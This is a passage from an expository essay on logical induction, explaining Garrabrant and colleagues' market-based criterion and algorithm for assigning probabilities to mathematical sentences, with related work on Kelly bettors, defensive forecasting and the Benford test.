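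The difficulty arises because traders respond to the same day's prices, which must themselves take account of the traders' orders. Continuity is one way to guarantee that some set of prices fits the orders it produces. Garrabrant and colleagues mention others, such as hiding the prices and letting traders draw random truth values instead, so that a sentence priced at 30 cents comes out true in 30% of draws.

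Given the requirement that trades vary continuously with prices, "Logical Induction" proves that for every deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion relative to it. So there is a logical inductor for PA, for the standard axioms of set theory and for any other theory whose axioms a program can list. The proof consists of an algorithm, which the next section describes.

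This result is surprising because Mercier and colleagues argued that no program can calculate coherent probabilities over PA. The theorem avoids that obstacle because a logical inductor's prices don't have to be coherent on any given day. They can contain any number of mistakes, as long as no efficient trader can keep profiting from them without limit. The market must be computable, but it has no time limit and may take far longer to set its prices than the traders take to choose their orders.

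### What counts as evidence in a market

When a theorem enters Dₙ, its only direct effect is that the worlds in which it is false stop being plausible, which changes the range of values a trader's holdings might have. The proof of "φ or ψ", for example, raised the lowest plausible value of the trader's holdings from −$5 to +$5. The definition of a logical inductor contains no rule for changing the prices of φ and ψ in response, but a market that keeps selling both shares so cheaply does not satisfy it.

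The student who conditioned on the theorem about sums of three primes based her conclusion on how likely she had thought the theorem would be if Goldbach's conjecture were true, and how likely if it were false. The logical induction criterion doesn't require these numbers, which statisticians call likelihoods. Dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B gives a conditional probability, but the criterion doesn't require tomorrow's price of A to equal that number if someone proves B tonight.

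The logical induction criterion tests relevance differently. A consideration bears on a class of sentences if an efficient trader could use it to make unlimited profits, at limited risk, from a market that ignored it. In the example of the sums of ones, suppose the market keeps charging 50 cents for "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even" however many ones there are. A trader can count the ones, buy when the number is even and sell when it is odd. If it limits the number of unsettled bets it holds, it exploits the market. Counting the ones is therefore evidence about these sentences, and a market that cannot be exploited must eventually reflect it in its prices.

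Many kinds of evidence pass this test. A trader doesn't need a proof, or even an explanation of why its method works. It could generate conjectures by some obscure rule, as long as enough of them turned out to be theorems. A mathematician's track record can therefore count as evidence for her conjectures. A trader can also exploit a mismatch between two prices, such as those of φ and "not not φ", without knowing what either sentence means. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is one of the main reasons the framework succeeds. Earlier methods for combining expert advice required predictions from every expert, whereas a trader can contribute by finding a single inconsistency in the prices.

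The test also excludes some things that we might want to call evidence, such as patterns that take more than polynomial time to find and facts that support only one profitable bet. For example, someone who saw only a connection between Zhang's theorem and the twin prime conjecture would have a reason to bet on just one sentence. To show that a market was wrong to ignore such connections, she would need a trading rule that kept making money from them.

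Leaving out the likelihoods makes a change of belief harder to explain. A Bayesian who changes her mind about A after a proof of B can point to the numbers in her table that made the difference. In a logical inductor, the new price of A depends on the combined orders of many traders, and there may be no short explanation for it. Garrabrant and colleagues admitted in 2017 that the way their market updates its prices is "not very transparent", and left open whether someone could find clearer principles for individual steps.

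Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that everything depends on the theory behind the deductive process. A market that receives the theorems of PA has to accept them all, because no plausible world makes them false, so the framework can't be used to explain why anyone should trust PA. They would like the explanation to be that people who rely on PA make good bets. Their objection fairly describes the framework's limits, but Hacking's reasoner has the same problem, since she also assumes that whatever someone proves is true.

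Their other complaint, that the market ignores the structure of sentences containing "every" or "some", is too broad. Garrabrant and colleagues include the axioms for these words among the theorems of the deductive process, so the market eventually receives sentences such as "if 7 has property F, then some number has property F". But it has no rule that sets the probability of "some number has property F" to the limit of the probabilities that longer and longer finite searches find such a number. Hutter and colleagues required their prior to follow this rule, and no program can approximate the resulting prior.

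Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different kind of share. The owner of a share in "some number has property F" may choose a finite list of numbers and exchange the share for one in the claim that a number on the list has the property. This rule makes direct use of the word "some". They acknowledge, however, that their market lacks a prediction market's usual incentive for traders to keep betting until the price matches their own probability for the sentence.

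### How the criterion weakens the Dutch book condition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the conclusion of the classical argument for coherence has stronger and weaker forms. One version requires certainty only about the truths of propositional logic, which a truth table can establish, while others require it about all logical truths. Even the first version requires immediate certainty about Peirce's law. Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker condition that a limited reasoner could meet, and Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as such a condition.

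The logical induction criterion is weaker than the classical requirement, first, in how much it lets the reasoner lose. The woman who gave 50% to a digit's being even and 60% to its being odd lost 8 cents on two tickets, which was enough in the classical argument to show that she was irrational. Under the logical induction criterion she may make this mistake once or a thousand times, as long as nobody can keep profiting from such mistakes forever. Peirce's law is true in every plausible world from day one, so a trader can profit at once if it is cheap, but the criterion doesn't require the market to correct the price quickly.

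The criterion also limits the bookie in Eells's objection, who needed only one logical fact that the reasoner didn't know. If he knows that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, he can still take her 89 cents. If she never corrected her price, he could repeat the bet every day and exploit her with that one digit, as the trader did with "1 + 1 = 2". But if she corrects each such price once the proof arrives, his profit from any one digit is limited, so he needs an endless supply of digits to exploit her this way. A trader's program has a finite length, so it can store only finitely many digits and must calculate the rest in the time allowed. Suppose the bet on day n is about the digit in position 2ⁿ. No known method calculates that digit in time polynomial in n, so the reasoner can keep giving "it is a 7" a probability of one in ten without any obvious risk of being exploited.

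The third change is to the set of worlds used to judge whether a loss is guaranteed. The classical argument uses all the logically possible worlds, while Garrabrant and colleagues use the worlds that are plausible on the day, much as Hacking had proposed. The bookie's ticket is no longer a certain winner on the day he sells it, because he is wrong about the digit in some worlds that are still plausible. It becomes a certain winner when the deductive process rules those worlds out.

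The new criterion is stricter in one respect, however. A classical Dutch book has to make money in every possible world, whereas a trader exploits a market if its losses are limited and its gains are unlimited according to *some* of the plausible worlds. Suppose that PA never refutes φ, but the market lets its price fall towards 0. A trader buys one share when the price is 50 cents or less, another at 25 or less, another at 12.5 or less, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it owns grows without limit. Every day, some plausible world still makes φ true, and each share is worth $1 in that world, so the trader exploits the market.

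A classical bookie couldn't guarantee a profit against a reasoner who gives φ probability 0 here, because φ might be false, and the reasoner would then lose nothing. The trader may also never collect its profit. If PA is consistent, it can't refute the sentence "PA proves a contradiction", although the sentence is false. A logical inductor over PA must still keep the price of that sentence from falling to 0, or a trader could exploit the market by buying shares that will never pay.

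## How the market is computed and how a trader gains influence

The logical induction criterion defines which markets count as logical inductors but gives no way to find one. Garrabrant and colleagues supply an algorithm made of three programs. A market maker finds prices at which a given order can gain at most a tiny amount. A budgeter shrinks the orders of any trader that could lose more than a set allowance. A trading firm adds up the budgeted orders of all efficiently computable traders. Each day the firm submits the total as a single order, and the market maker sets that day's prices in response.

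### The market maker

Suppose there is only one trader and one sentence. The market maker chooses a price at which the trader does nothing, if there is one. Continuity guarantees such a price if the trader would buy at some prices and sell at others. If the trader would buy at every price, the market maker charges $1, which is the most a share can turn out to be worth. If the trader would sell at every price, the market maker pays $0.

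The same method works when several traders' orders are added together. Suppose that at price p, one trader orders 0.9 − p shares and another orders 0.5 − p. Their combined order is 1.4 − 2p, which is zero at 70 cents. At that price, the more optimistic trader buys a fifth of a share and the other sells a fifth, so one trader's gain equals the other's loss.

With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the price of another, as it does for the trader that compares φ with "not not φ". The market maker therefore has to find all the prices at once. If the order involves m sentences, a list of their prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous rule that moves points of such a cube to points of the same cube must leave at least one point where it was. Garrabrant and colleagues apply the theorem to this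 rule:

new price = old price + number of shares ordered at the old prices,

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but the rule raises the price of anything the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell. If the rule leaves a list of prices unchanged, then for each sentence the trader is buying at $1, selling at $0 or doing nothing. Its trade gains nothing in any world.

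These exact prices may not be fractions, so the market maker approximates them. On day n, it tries lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the day's order would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The order involves finitely many sentences, so each list requires only finitely many checks. The total gain over all days is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. Sentences outside the day's order get a price of 0, which means only that no trader is dealing in them yet.

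The market maker does not use the proved theorems. Its guarantee covers every world, including those in which a proved theorem is false. A theorem can affect prices only through traders' orders, either because a trader's program has worked it out or because it changes how much the budgeter lets the trader risk.

### The budgeter

The market maker keeps the traders' combined gain small, but one trader could still gain without limit if another lost just as much. The algorithm prevents this by limiting each trader's losses to an allowance of b dollars, where b is a whole number.

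Each day the budgeter checks the trader's record. If the trader's own orders ever brought its worth down to −b or below, in any world that was plausible on that day, the budgeter cancels all its later orders. Otherwise it calculates, for each world W that is still plausible,

money left in W = b + worth in W of all earlier trades.

If the new order could lose more than this in some plausible world, the budgeter scales the whole order down until it no longer can. The scaling factor varies continuously with the day's prices, so the scaled order is still a valid trading strategy.

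Suppose a trader's first order is for ten shares in φ at 30 cents each, so it could lose $3. With an allowance of $2, the budgeter cuts the order to six and two-thirds shares. It also cancels all the trader's later orders, because the original order could have lost more than the allowance. With an allowance of $4, the full order goes through, and the trader has $1 left in the worlds where φ is false. If φ then enters the deductive process, those worlds stop being plausible. The shares are worth $10, so the trader has gained $7 and can risk up to $11 on its next order.

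A budgeted trader can never lose more than b. If a trader's worth always stays above −b, the budgeter doesn't change the trader's orders. Any trader that exploits a market has some limit on its losses, so it still exploits the market when b is large enough.

### The trading firm

The trading firm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time. The firm instead lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each program it is considering for the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid strategy in that time, the firm uses it. Otherwise, the firm makes no trade for that pair that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list.

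Nobody knows in advance how large an allowance a trader will need, so the firm runs a separate copy of each trader for every b = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Trader k joins on day k, and its copy with allowance b gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The firm's order on day n is the sum, over all k up to n and all b, of

2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (trader k's order, budgeted with allowance b).

Each trader has infinitely many copies, but there is a limit to how much it can have lost by day n. All copies with allowances above that limit place the same order, so the firm can add up their weights in one step.

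The copy with allowance b loses at most b dollars before weighting. The firm's total loss is therefore at most

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = $2.

### Why no trader can exploit the market

Suppose that trader k could exploit these prices. Joining on day k costs it at most a fixed amount, so it would still exploit them after its late start. For some allowance b, the budgeter leaves its orders alone. The other copies lose at most $2 between them, so in every plausible world

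firm's worth ≥ 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (this copy's worth) − 2.

If an efficiently computable trader exploited the market, its copy's worth would have no upper limit, so the firm's worth would have none either. But the market maker keeps the firm's gains below $1, so no such trader can exploit the market.

Because the firm's worth is always below $1, the same inequality keeps each copy's worth below 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. With an allowance of $1, the limit is $6,144 for the tenth trader on the list and about $8 × 10³⁰ for the hundredth. The proof therefore allows the market to make enormous mistakes before it has to correct a pattern that only a trader far down the list can detect.

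### How a record of successful bets becomes influence

The link between winning bets and moving prices is clearest in a simpler market. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assume that all traders follow the Kelly rule, which tells a bettor to stake the fraction of her wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth after the bet. They prove that supply and demand balance when the price equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth, so a trader who gains wealth by winning bets has more influence on the price.

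Suppose two traders start with $1 each and bet on a sequence of sentences. One gives every sentence a probability of 90% and the other 50%, so the first price is the average, 70 cents. The Kelly rule tells the confident trader to stake two-thirds of her dollar on the first sentence, which buys about 0.95 shares. The other trader sells her those shares, risking about 29 cents. If the sentence is true, the confident trader gains those 29 cents from the other trader.

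| Results so far | Wealth of the 90% trader | Wealth of the 50% trader | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $1.00 | $1.00 | 0.700 |
| true | $1.29 | $0.71 | 0.757 |
| true, true | $1.53 | $0.47 | 0.806 |
| true, false | $0.53 | $1.47 | 0.606 |

A Bayesian would reach the same numbers by treating the traders as two hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 50%. After one true sentence, the posterior probability of the 90% hypothesis is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7, or about 64%, and that share of the $2 in the market is $1.29. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, in general, each trader's share of the wealth changes exactly as the probability of a hypothesis does under Bayes' rule. In their simulation of 100 Kelly bettors with randomly chosen beliefs, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event, although no bettor changed her beliefs.

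They also show that the market can't do much worse than its best trader, even if an adversary chooses the results. Each forecast's score is ln(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. The market's total score is never more than ln(1/w) above that of a trader who began with a share w of the wealth. With two traders who start with equal wealth, the gap is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however long the sequence is. This limit holds because trading only moves wealth between traders, so no trader can end up with more than all of it.

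Traders in logical induction differ from the bettors in this model in three ways. Kelly bettors trade with one another, whereas in logical induction the market maker takes the other side of the firm's order. A Kelly bettor needs a probability for every sentence she bets on, but a trader can act on a mismatch between two prices alone. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that the result is known at the end of each round, so each bettor knows how much money she has for the next bet. But a logical inductor may never receive a proof that settles a bet, so the budgeter has to calculate what the trader's holdings would be worth in the worst plausible world.

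Success also affects prices less automatically than it does with Kelly bettors, who stake more as they grow richer. In the algorithm, a trader's weight stays the same when it wins. Winning lets the trader place larger orders before the budgeter scales them down, but the trader's program has to place them. Suppose the trader that ordered 0.9 − p shares has won enough to double its orders and does so, while the other still orders 0.5 − p. The combined order becomes 2.3 − 3p, and the price rises from 70 cents to about 77. An equally successful trader that keeps its orders small gains no influence.

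Losses reduce a trader's weight directly. The copies of trader k start with a total weight of 2⁻ᵏ. Once the trader's worth in some plausible world falls to −$5, the copies with allowances of $1 to $5 stop trading. This leaves 1/32 of the original weight, and each further dollar of losses halves what remains. A Bayesian hypothesis's probability also shrinks by a factor when it predicts badly, but the budgeter penalizes losses that were only possible. If a trader stakes $5 on a sentence and a proof later shows that the trader was right, the stopped copies don't start again.

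The starting weights work like prior probabilities, so the algorithm still needs something like a prior over trading programs, even though the criterion removes the need for one over mathematical sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues don't specify the order in which the firm lists the traders, so a trader may have a weight of 1/2 in one version of the algorithm and almost none in another.

### Defensive forecasting

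A method for predicting a sequence of zeros and ones was a precursor of the market maker. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, describes it as a game between three players. In each round, Skeptic announces a continuous rule for how much he will bet at each possible probability. Forecaster then announces a probability, and Reality announces the result. The paper proves that Forecaster can stop Skeptic's capital from growing, whatever Reality does. The proof is the argument given above for a market with one trader and one sentence.

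This turns a test of forecasts into a way of making them. Suppose we want events that get a forecast of 30% to happen about 30% of the time. We write down a betting strategy that would make a lot of money if they didn't, then choose forecasts that prevent it from making money. Vovk and colleagues tested a method of this kind on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, they rose again, with a pause around 50%. The program found each forecast by halving an interval ten times, which is far quicker than the market maker's search.

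The statistician Philip Dawid devised a sequence in which the next bit is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The sentences χₙ create the same difficulty for a market, and continuity resolves it in both cases, with forecasts that approach 50%. Vovk's *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) shows that a forecaster who may choose her forecasts at random can also withstand discontinuous strategies. The proof smooths out the jumps in these strategies and then applies the result for continuous ones.

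Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea to Leonid Levin, who showed in 1976 that some forecasting strategy passes a universal statistical test whatever the outcomes. No program can calculate Levin's forecasts, but a computable betting strategy leads to computable forecasts. The trading firm uses this by combining infinitely many strategies into one order that a program can still calculate.

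Logical induction extends defensive forecasting to many logically related sentences at once and to bets that may never be settled. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) notes the similarity between the two methods and uses a market of gamblers to predict observations instead of theorems. Suppose every second bit in a sequence copies the one before it, and the other bits follow no known rule. Kosoy's method learns the copying rule without a hypothesis about the other bits.

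### Does every logical inductor come from a market of traders?

The algorithm produces one kind of logical inductor, and others may satisfy the criterion without simulating any traders. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a forum post, argues that a market of traders could also have produced those inductors' prices. Its proof starts with any unexploitable prices and a trader T with a limited budget, and adds a trader M that always places the opposite order. The two orders cancel, so the market clears at the given prices. T's losses are limited and it can't exploit the prices, so its gains are limited too. M loses only what T gains, so it won't run out of money if its budget is large enough. To cover all polynomial-time traders, M opposes their combined order.

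The proof establishes less than this. M's order cancels T's at every price, so the market would clear at any prices, not just the ones we started with. We could fix this by making M order an additional (target price − p) shares in each sentence. The combined order would then be zero only at the target prices, where the additional order costs M nothing. But M's program would have to include the prices that the market was supposed to produce.

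The step to infinitely many traders also needs more care, because the limits on individual traders' gains may grow faster than the traders' weights shrink. If trader k can gain 4ᵏ dollars and has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, the weighted gains can add up to an unlimited amount, and M would need an unlimited budget. A finite total budget for the traders doesn't prevent this, because it limits only their losses. Smaller weights, chosen to suit the particular prices, would solve the problem.

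A reader of the post objects that in the 2016 algorithm no trader takes the other side of the firm's trades. The reader suggests that the market already includes such a trader, because the opposite of a polynomial-time trader is also a polynomial-time trader. But the two traders can have different weights, and the budgeter may stop one and not the other, so their orders needn't cancel. We can still describe any logical inductor's prices as those of a market if we add a suitable trader, but this gives no reason to think that the prices moved because some traders had won and others had lost. Only the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues guarantees that.

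### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed. They call the algorithm's running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the firm lists traders and the market maker lists fractions. They also concede that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime".

The reasons lie in the three programs. If a day's order involves only 20 sentences, they have about a million combinations of true and false. There are also more than 10⁴⁰ ways to price them in whole cents, and the market maker may need much finer prices. The firm adds a trader every day, and the budgeter has to check each trader's entire record against the plausible worlds.

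The same method would work with linear-time traders instead of polynomial-time ones, although the market would lose some of its good properties. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some trade-off between the time spent on each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle, but they leave its size as an open problem. They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run but which shares its basic approach with many practical methods for combining predictions. They hope logical induction will lead to useful methods in the same way. The algorithm has no way to focus on particular questions, so someone who wanted its probability for the twin prime conjecture would have to run the whole market.

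## What patterns the market learns from

A trader can profit from any regularity that its program can find quickly and that the prices don't reflect. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to prove theorems about what the prices of every logical inductor must come to reflect. In each proof, they suppose that the prices lack some property, describe an efficiently computable trader that could then exploit the market, and conclude that a logical inductor's prices must have the property, because no such trader can exploit a logical inductor. The theorems therefore apply to any market that meets the criterion, whether or not it uses the algorithm in the previous section.

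### Convergence and coherence in the limit

The first theorem states that the price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could repeatedly buy a share when the price was low and sell it when the price was high. To meet the continuity requirement, it starts buying at 45 cents and finishes by 40, then starts selling at 55 and finishes by 60. It never owns more than one share, so it never has more than 50 cents at risk, and it gains at least 10 cents from every full swing. Endless swings would give it unlimited profits, whether or not φ is true.

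This trader's program must contain the right two prices. Nobody has to know those prices in advance, because the criterion covers all efficiently computable traders, including one for every pair of fractions.

The second theorem states that the final prices are coherent. Theorems end at 1, refutable sentences end at 0, and if two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" ends at the sum of their prices. For example, if φ and ψ can't both be true, their prices can't settle near 30 and 20 cents while the price of "φ or ψ" settles near 60. Once the deductive process has ruled out the worlds in which both are true, a trader can sell "φ or ψ" for 60 cents and buy φ and ψ for 50. The shares cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trade the next day. The same kind of repeated profit prevents a theorem from settling at 90 cents, just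 as it prevented "1 + 1 = 2" from staying at 50.

By Gaifman's result, these final prices correspond to a measure on the completions of PA. As with all coherent probabilities over PA, no program can calculate them, even though a program calculates each day's prices. Nor can any program tell how far the prices still have to move. More precisely, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can, for every sentence and every margin, such as 1 cent, name a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. With such a program, we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof. The other would look for a margin and a day, later than the one named for that margin, on which the price is more than the margin below $1. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the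 second never does. If it isn't, its final price is below $1, as a later section explains, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no program can name the days.

Convergence and coherence in the limit do not require much skill. Demski's estimates also approach coherent probabilities. A reasoner could even give every sentence probability 0 until someone proves it and 1 afterwards, and she would end up certain of all theorems without having anticipated any of them. The more useful results about logical induction concern the market's prices for sentences that have not yet been proved.

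### Anticipating proofs

Suppose a program takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove that it does so for every n. PA can still prove the claim for any particular n, because the calculation serves as a proof. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is quick to write down, but the program may run for so long that φₙ enters the deductive process long after day n.

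Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can write down a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on day n, approaches 1, however fast the lengths of the proofs grow. They call this result provability induction. If every sentence in the sequence is refutable instead, the price approaches 0.

If the theorem failed, the price of φₙ on day n would be below, say, 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait until a proof made it worth $1 in every plausible world, and then repeat. It would never have more than 90 cents tied up in an unsettled bet and would gain at least 10 cents each time.

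The trader may have to wait a very long time to collect. Suppose φₙ takes 10ⁿ days to prove. If the trader buys φ₂ on day 2, it collects on day 100. If it then buys φ₁₀₀, it collects on day 10¹⁰⁰. It still exploits the market, because the definition sets no deadline for profits. But if only this trader could correct the market, the sequence might stay mispriced for an absurdly long time. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that they chose the trader to make the proof easy, and that cleverer ones would profit faster. Even so, the theorem doesn't give a day by which the price must reach any particular level.

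Checking the nth sentence on the nth day is an arbitrary choice. If a program can list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on efficiently, it can also list φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on. The theorem applies to this list too, so the price on day n of the n²th sentence must also approach 1 as n grows. A further theorem, on the persistence of knowledge, shows that for large n the price of φₙ is close to 1 on day n and every day after.

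Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician who worked with Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan produced formulas, often without proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. Ramanujan stands for the program that writes down the sentences, and the slow verification stands for the deductive process. Once Hardy has confirmed enough formulas, he starts to trust new ones whose proofs are far beyond him.

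This kind of trust rests on a source's record rather than on anything in the new formula. A Bayesian who conditions on proved theorems can also learn from such a record, but only if her prior connects the formulas. If she treated them as independent, as the second student treated Goldbach's conjecture and the claim about sums of three primes, a thousand proofs wouldn't change her opinion of the next formula. Hacking's rule allows that prior, but the logical induction criterion doesn't allow the corresponding prices to continue forever, because a trader could keep buying the formulas cheaply.

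The theorem requires every sentence in the sequence to be provable, but the real Ramanujan sometimes made mistakes. If nine in ten of his formulas were correct and nobody had an efficient way to tell which, a price of 90 cents would seem more sensible than $1.

### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) had already proposed a test of whether a method handles such frequencies well. The test uses the sequence 3↑ⁿ3. The first term is 3³, or 27, and the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and its first digit will probably never be known.

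The numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are all powers of 3. The proportion of powers of 3 that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern called Benford's law, so about 30.1% begin with a 1. A reasoner who has to judge quickly whether 3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1, for some n above 2, seems to have no better answer than 30.1%. A method passes the Benford test if it runs within a set time limit and its probabilities for the sentences "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1" approach log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, as n grows.

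A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.301 into the program, so the 2015 paper also defines a general version. It covers any sequence of provable or refutable sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. To make this precise, let W be a program that selects some of the sentences within the time limit, and let k be its length in bits. The sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability p if, for some constant c and every such W, the proportion of provable sentences among the first m selected differs from p by less than

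c × k × √(log log m) / √m.

The bound shrinks at the same rate as the frequency of heads in real coin tosses converges, so a sequence of random tosses would meet it with probability 1. Longer programs get a looser bound because they can store a list of cases chosen for their outcomes. A method passes the general test if its probabilities approach p on every irreducible pattern.

The paper gives an algorithm that passes the test. To judge a sentence, it compares many candidate probabilities with the sentences already settled. Other programs each select a set of sentences that includes the one being judged. For each candidate and each set, the algorithm looks for a simple class of sentences that also includes the one being judged, and whose overlap with the set has a frequency of truth close to the candidate. A candidate scores badly if the class has to be complicated or if the frequency is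 far off. The algorithm chooses the candidate whose worst score across the sets is best.

For a provable sentence, this algorithm's probabilities also approach 1 as we keep adding "not not" to the front. But Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether the probabilities would converge at all for an independent sentence. In 2015, they asked whether any method subject to a time limit could pass the general test, converge on every sentence and have coherent limits. Logical induction has versions of all three properties, but it has no time limit.

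### Frequencies that no efficient rule can improve on

The corresponding theorem for markets needs its own definition of "looks random". Consider a rule that assigns each sentence φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 selects the sentence, 0 leaves it out, and values in between select it partially. The rule must be efficiently computable, may respond continuously to prices up to that day, and must give infinite total weight to the sequence, so that it doesn't stop after a few cases. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. Garrabrant and colleagues call the sequence pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to the market, if

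(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

approaches p for every such rule. In other words, no efficient way of selecting sentences does better or worse than p in the long run, even if it uses all the information in the prices.

Their theorem states that if a program can efficiently write down the sentences of such a sequence, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. In their main example, φₙ states that a certain digit of π is a 7. The digit's position comes from the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61 but the fourth is far too long to write out. A sentence about the digit in that position is easy to write down, but calculating the digit is hopeless. If no efficient rule can pick out positions where 7s are unusually common or rare, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 10 cents.

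Suppose instead that the price kept falling to 6 cents. A trader could buy whenever this happened. A hundred shares would cost $6 and bring in about $10, because about a tenth of them would turn out to be worth $1. The trader could be unlucky at first, and it has to avoid building up too many unsettled bets. The trader in the proof checks, within a limited number of steps, which of its earlier bets have been settled. It treats doubtful cases as unsettled and never holds more than one share's worth of unsettled bets.

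Although this cautious trader buys few sentences, the frequency of 7s among them must still approach one in ten. The numbers of shares it buys are weights produced by an efficient rule that responds to prices, and the definition of pseudorandomness requires the frequency to hold under such weights.

Provability induction is a special case of this theorem. If every sentence in the sequence is provable, then every selection has a frequency of 1, so the price approaches $1. If a fallible Ramanujan's formulas are right nine times in ten, and there is no efficient way to tell which ones are right, the prices of successive formulas approach 90 cents. Participants in the workshop Hahn described had wanted a prior that behaved similarly.

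The price of 10 cents is only temporary for each digit, because the deductive process eventually settles every φₙ and its price then goes to 0 or $1. By another theorem, if the price of every φₙ reaches at least 10 cents on some day from day n onwards, then for large n it must already be close to 10 cents or more on day n. Otherwise, a trader could buy cheaply on day n and sell after the rise, without waiting for anyone to calculate the digit.

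The result about π depends on an unproved assumption. Mathematicians haven't even shown that a tenth of π's digits are 7s, and the assumption requires much more than that. But if it is false because an efficient rule can find positions with extra 7s, a trader can use the rule, and the prices at those positions should rise. A stronger version of the theorem allows for this by letting the frequency vary from day to day and depend on the prices. Suppose each odd-numbered sentence states that a remote digit of π is a 7, and each even-numbered sentence states that a remote digit is even. Then 30% of the sentences are true overall, but an efficient rule can distinguish the two kinds. The stronger theorem gives prices that alternate between about 10 and 50 cents, provided that no efficient rule can predict the digits any better.

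Logical induction partly answers an old question about frequencies as evidence, which is what class of similar claims to count. "The program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to the sequence "it outputs 17 on input n" and also to "it outputs n on input 32", and the frequency of truth may be quite different in the two. The market doesn't need a single class, because traders who follow different sequences can all bet on the sentence. But the theorems only cover what happens far along each sequence, not how much each sequence should affect the price of this one sentence today.

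### Relations between sentences

So far, each theorem has concerned a single sequence. The program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 also gives us three related sequences: "the output on input n is 0", "the output on input n is 1" and "the output on input n is 2". None of them consists only of theorems, and their frequencies may depend on many clues. For each n, exactly one of the three sentences is true, so their prices should add up to $1 even when nobody can predict the output.

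When exactly one of three sentences about a program's output must be true, coherence in the limit doesn't stop a reasoner from giving all three probability 1 until the program finishes running. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor can't keep doing this over an efficiently computable sequence of such cases. If PA proves, for each n, that exactly one of the nth sentences in a fixed number of efficiently computable sequences is true, then the sum of those sentences' prices on day n approaches $1 as n grows.

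If the three prices kept coming out at 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader could sell one share of each and collect $1.20. Once the calculation is finished, exactly one share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 20 cents. Until then, all three sentences may be true in some plausible worlds, where the trader would owe $3, a loss of $1.80. It therefore waits for one set of bets to be settled before it sells another. If the prices added up to less than $1, it would buy all three shares instead.

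The same method works for other linear relations. Suppose that whenever a second program reports an error on input n, the first program outputs 0. The price of "the output is 0" should then be at least the price of "the second program reports an error". The difference between these prices is the price of a combination: one share of the first sentence minus one share of the second. This combination is worth at least 0 in every consistent world, so by the theorem, its price on day n can't stay noticeably below 0 for large n.

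In general, a combination is a constant plus some number of shares in each of several sentences. The numbers may change from day to day and depend continuously on prices. An efficient rule must produce the combinations, and their total size must stay below some fixed limit. If each day's combination is worth at least b in every consistent world, its price on that day must be at least b in the limit. The same holds with "at most" or "exactly" in place of "at least". Garrabrant and colleagues call this affine provability induction, where "affine" is the mathematical term for a combination with a constant added.

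Their most general theorem of this kind, affine coherence, also covers relations that hold only between final prices. For example, suppose each φₙ is an independent sentence whose price will end up at 40 cents or more. Logic alone does not set this minimum, because φₙ is false in some consistent worlds. But the theorem states that the price of φₙ on day n must also approach 40 cents or more as n grows. The market's prices therefore come to reflect patterns in its final prices before it reaches them, as well as patterns in theorems before it receives them.

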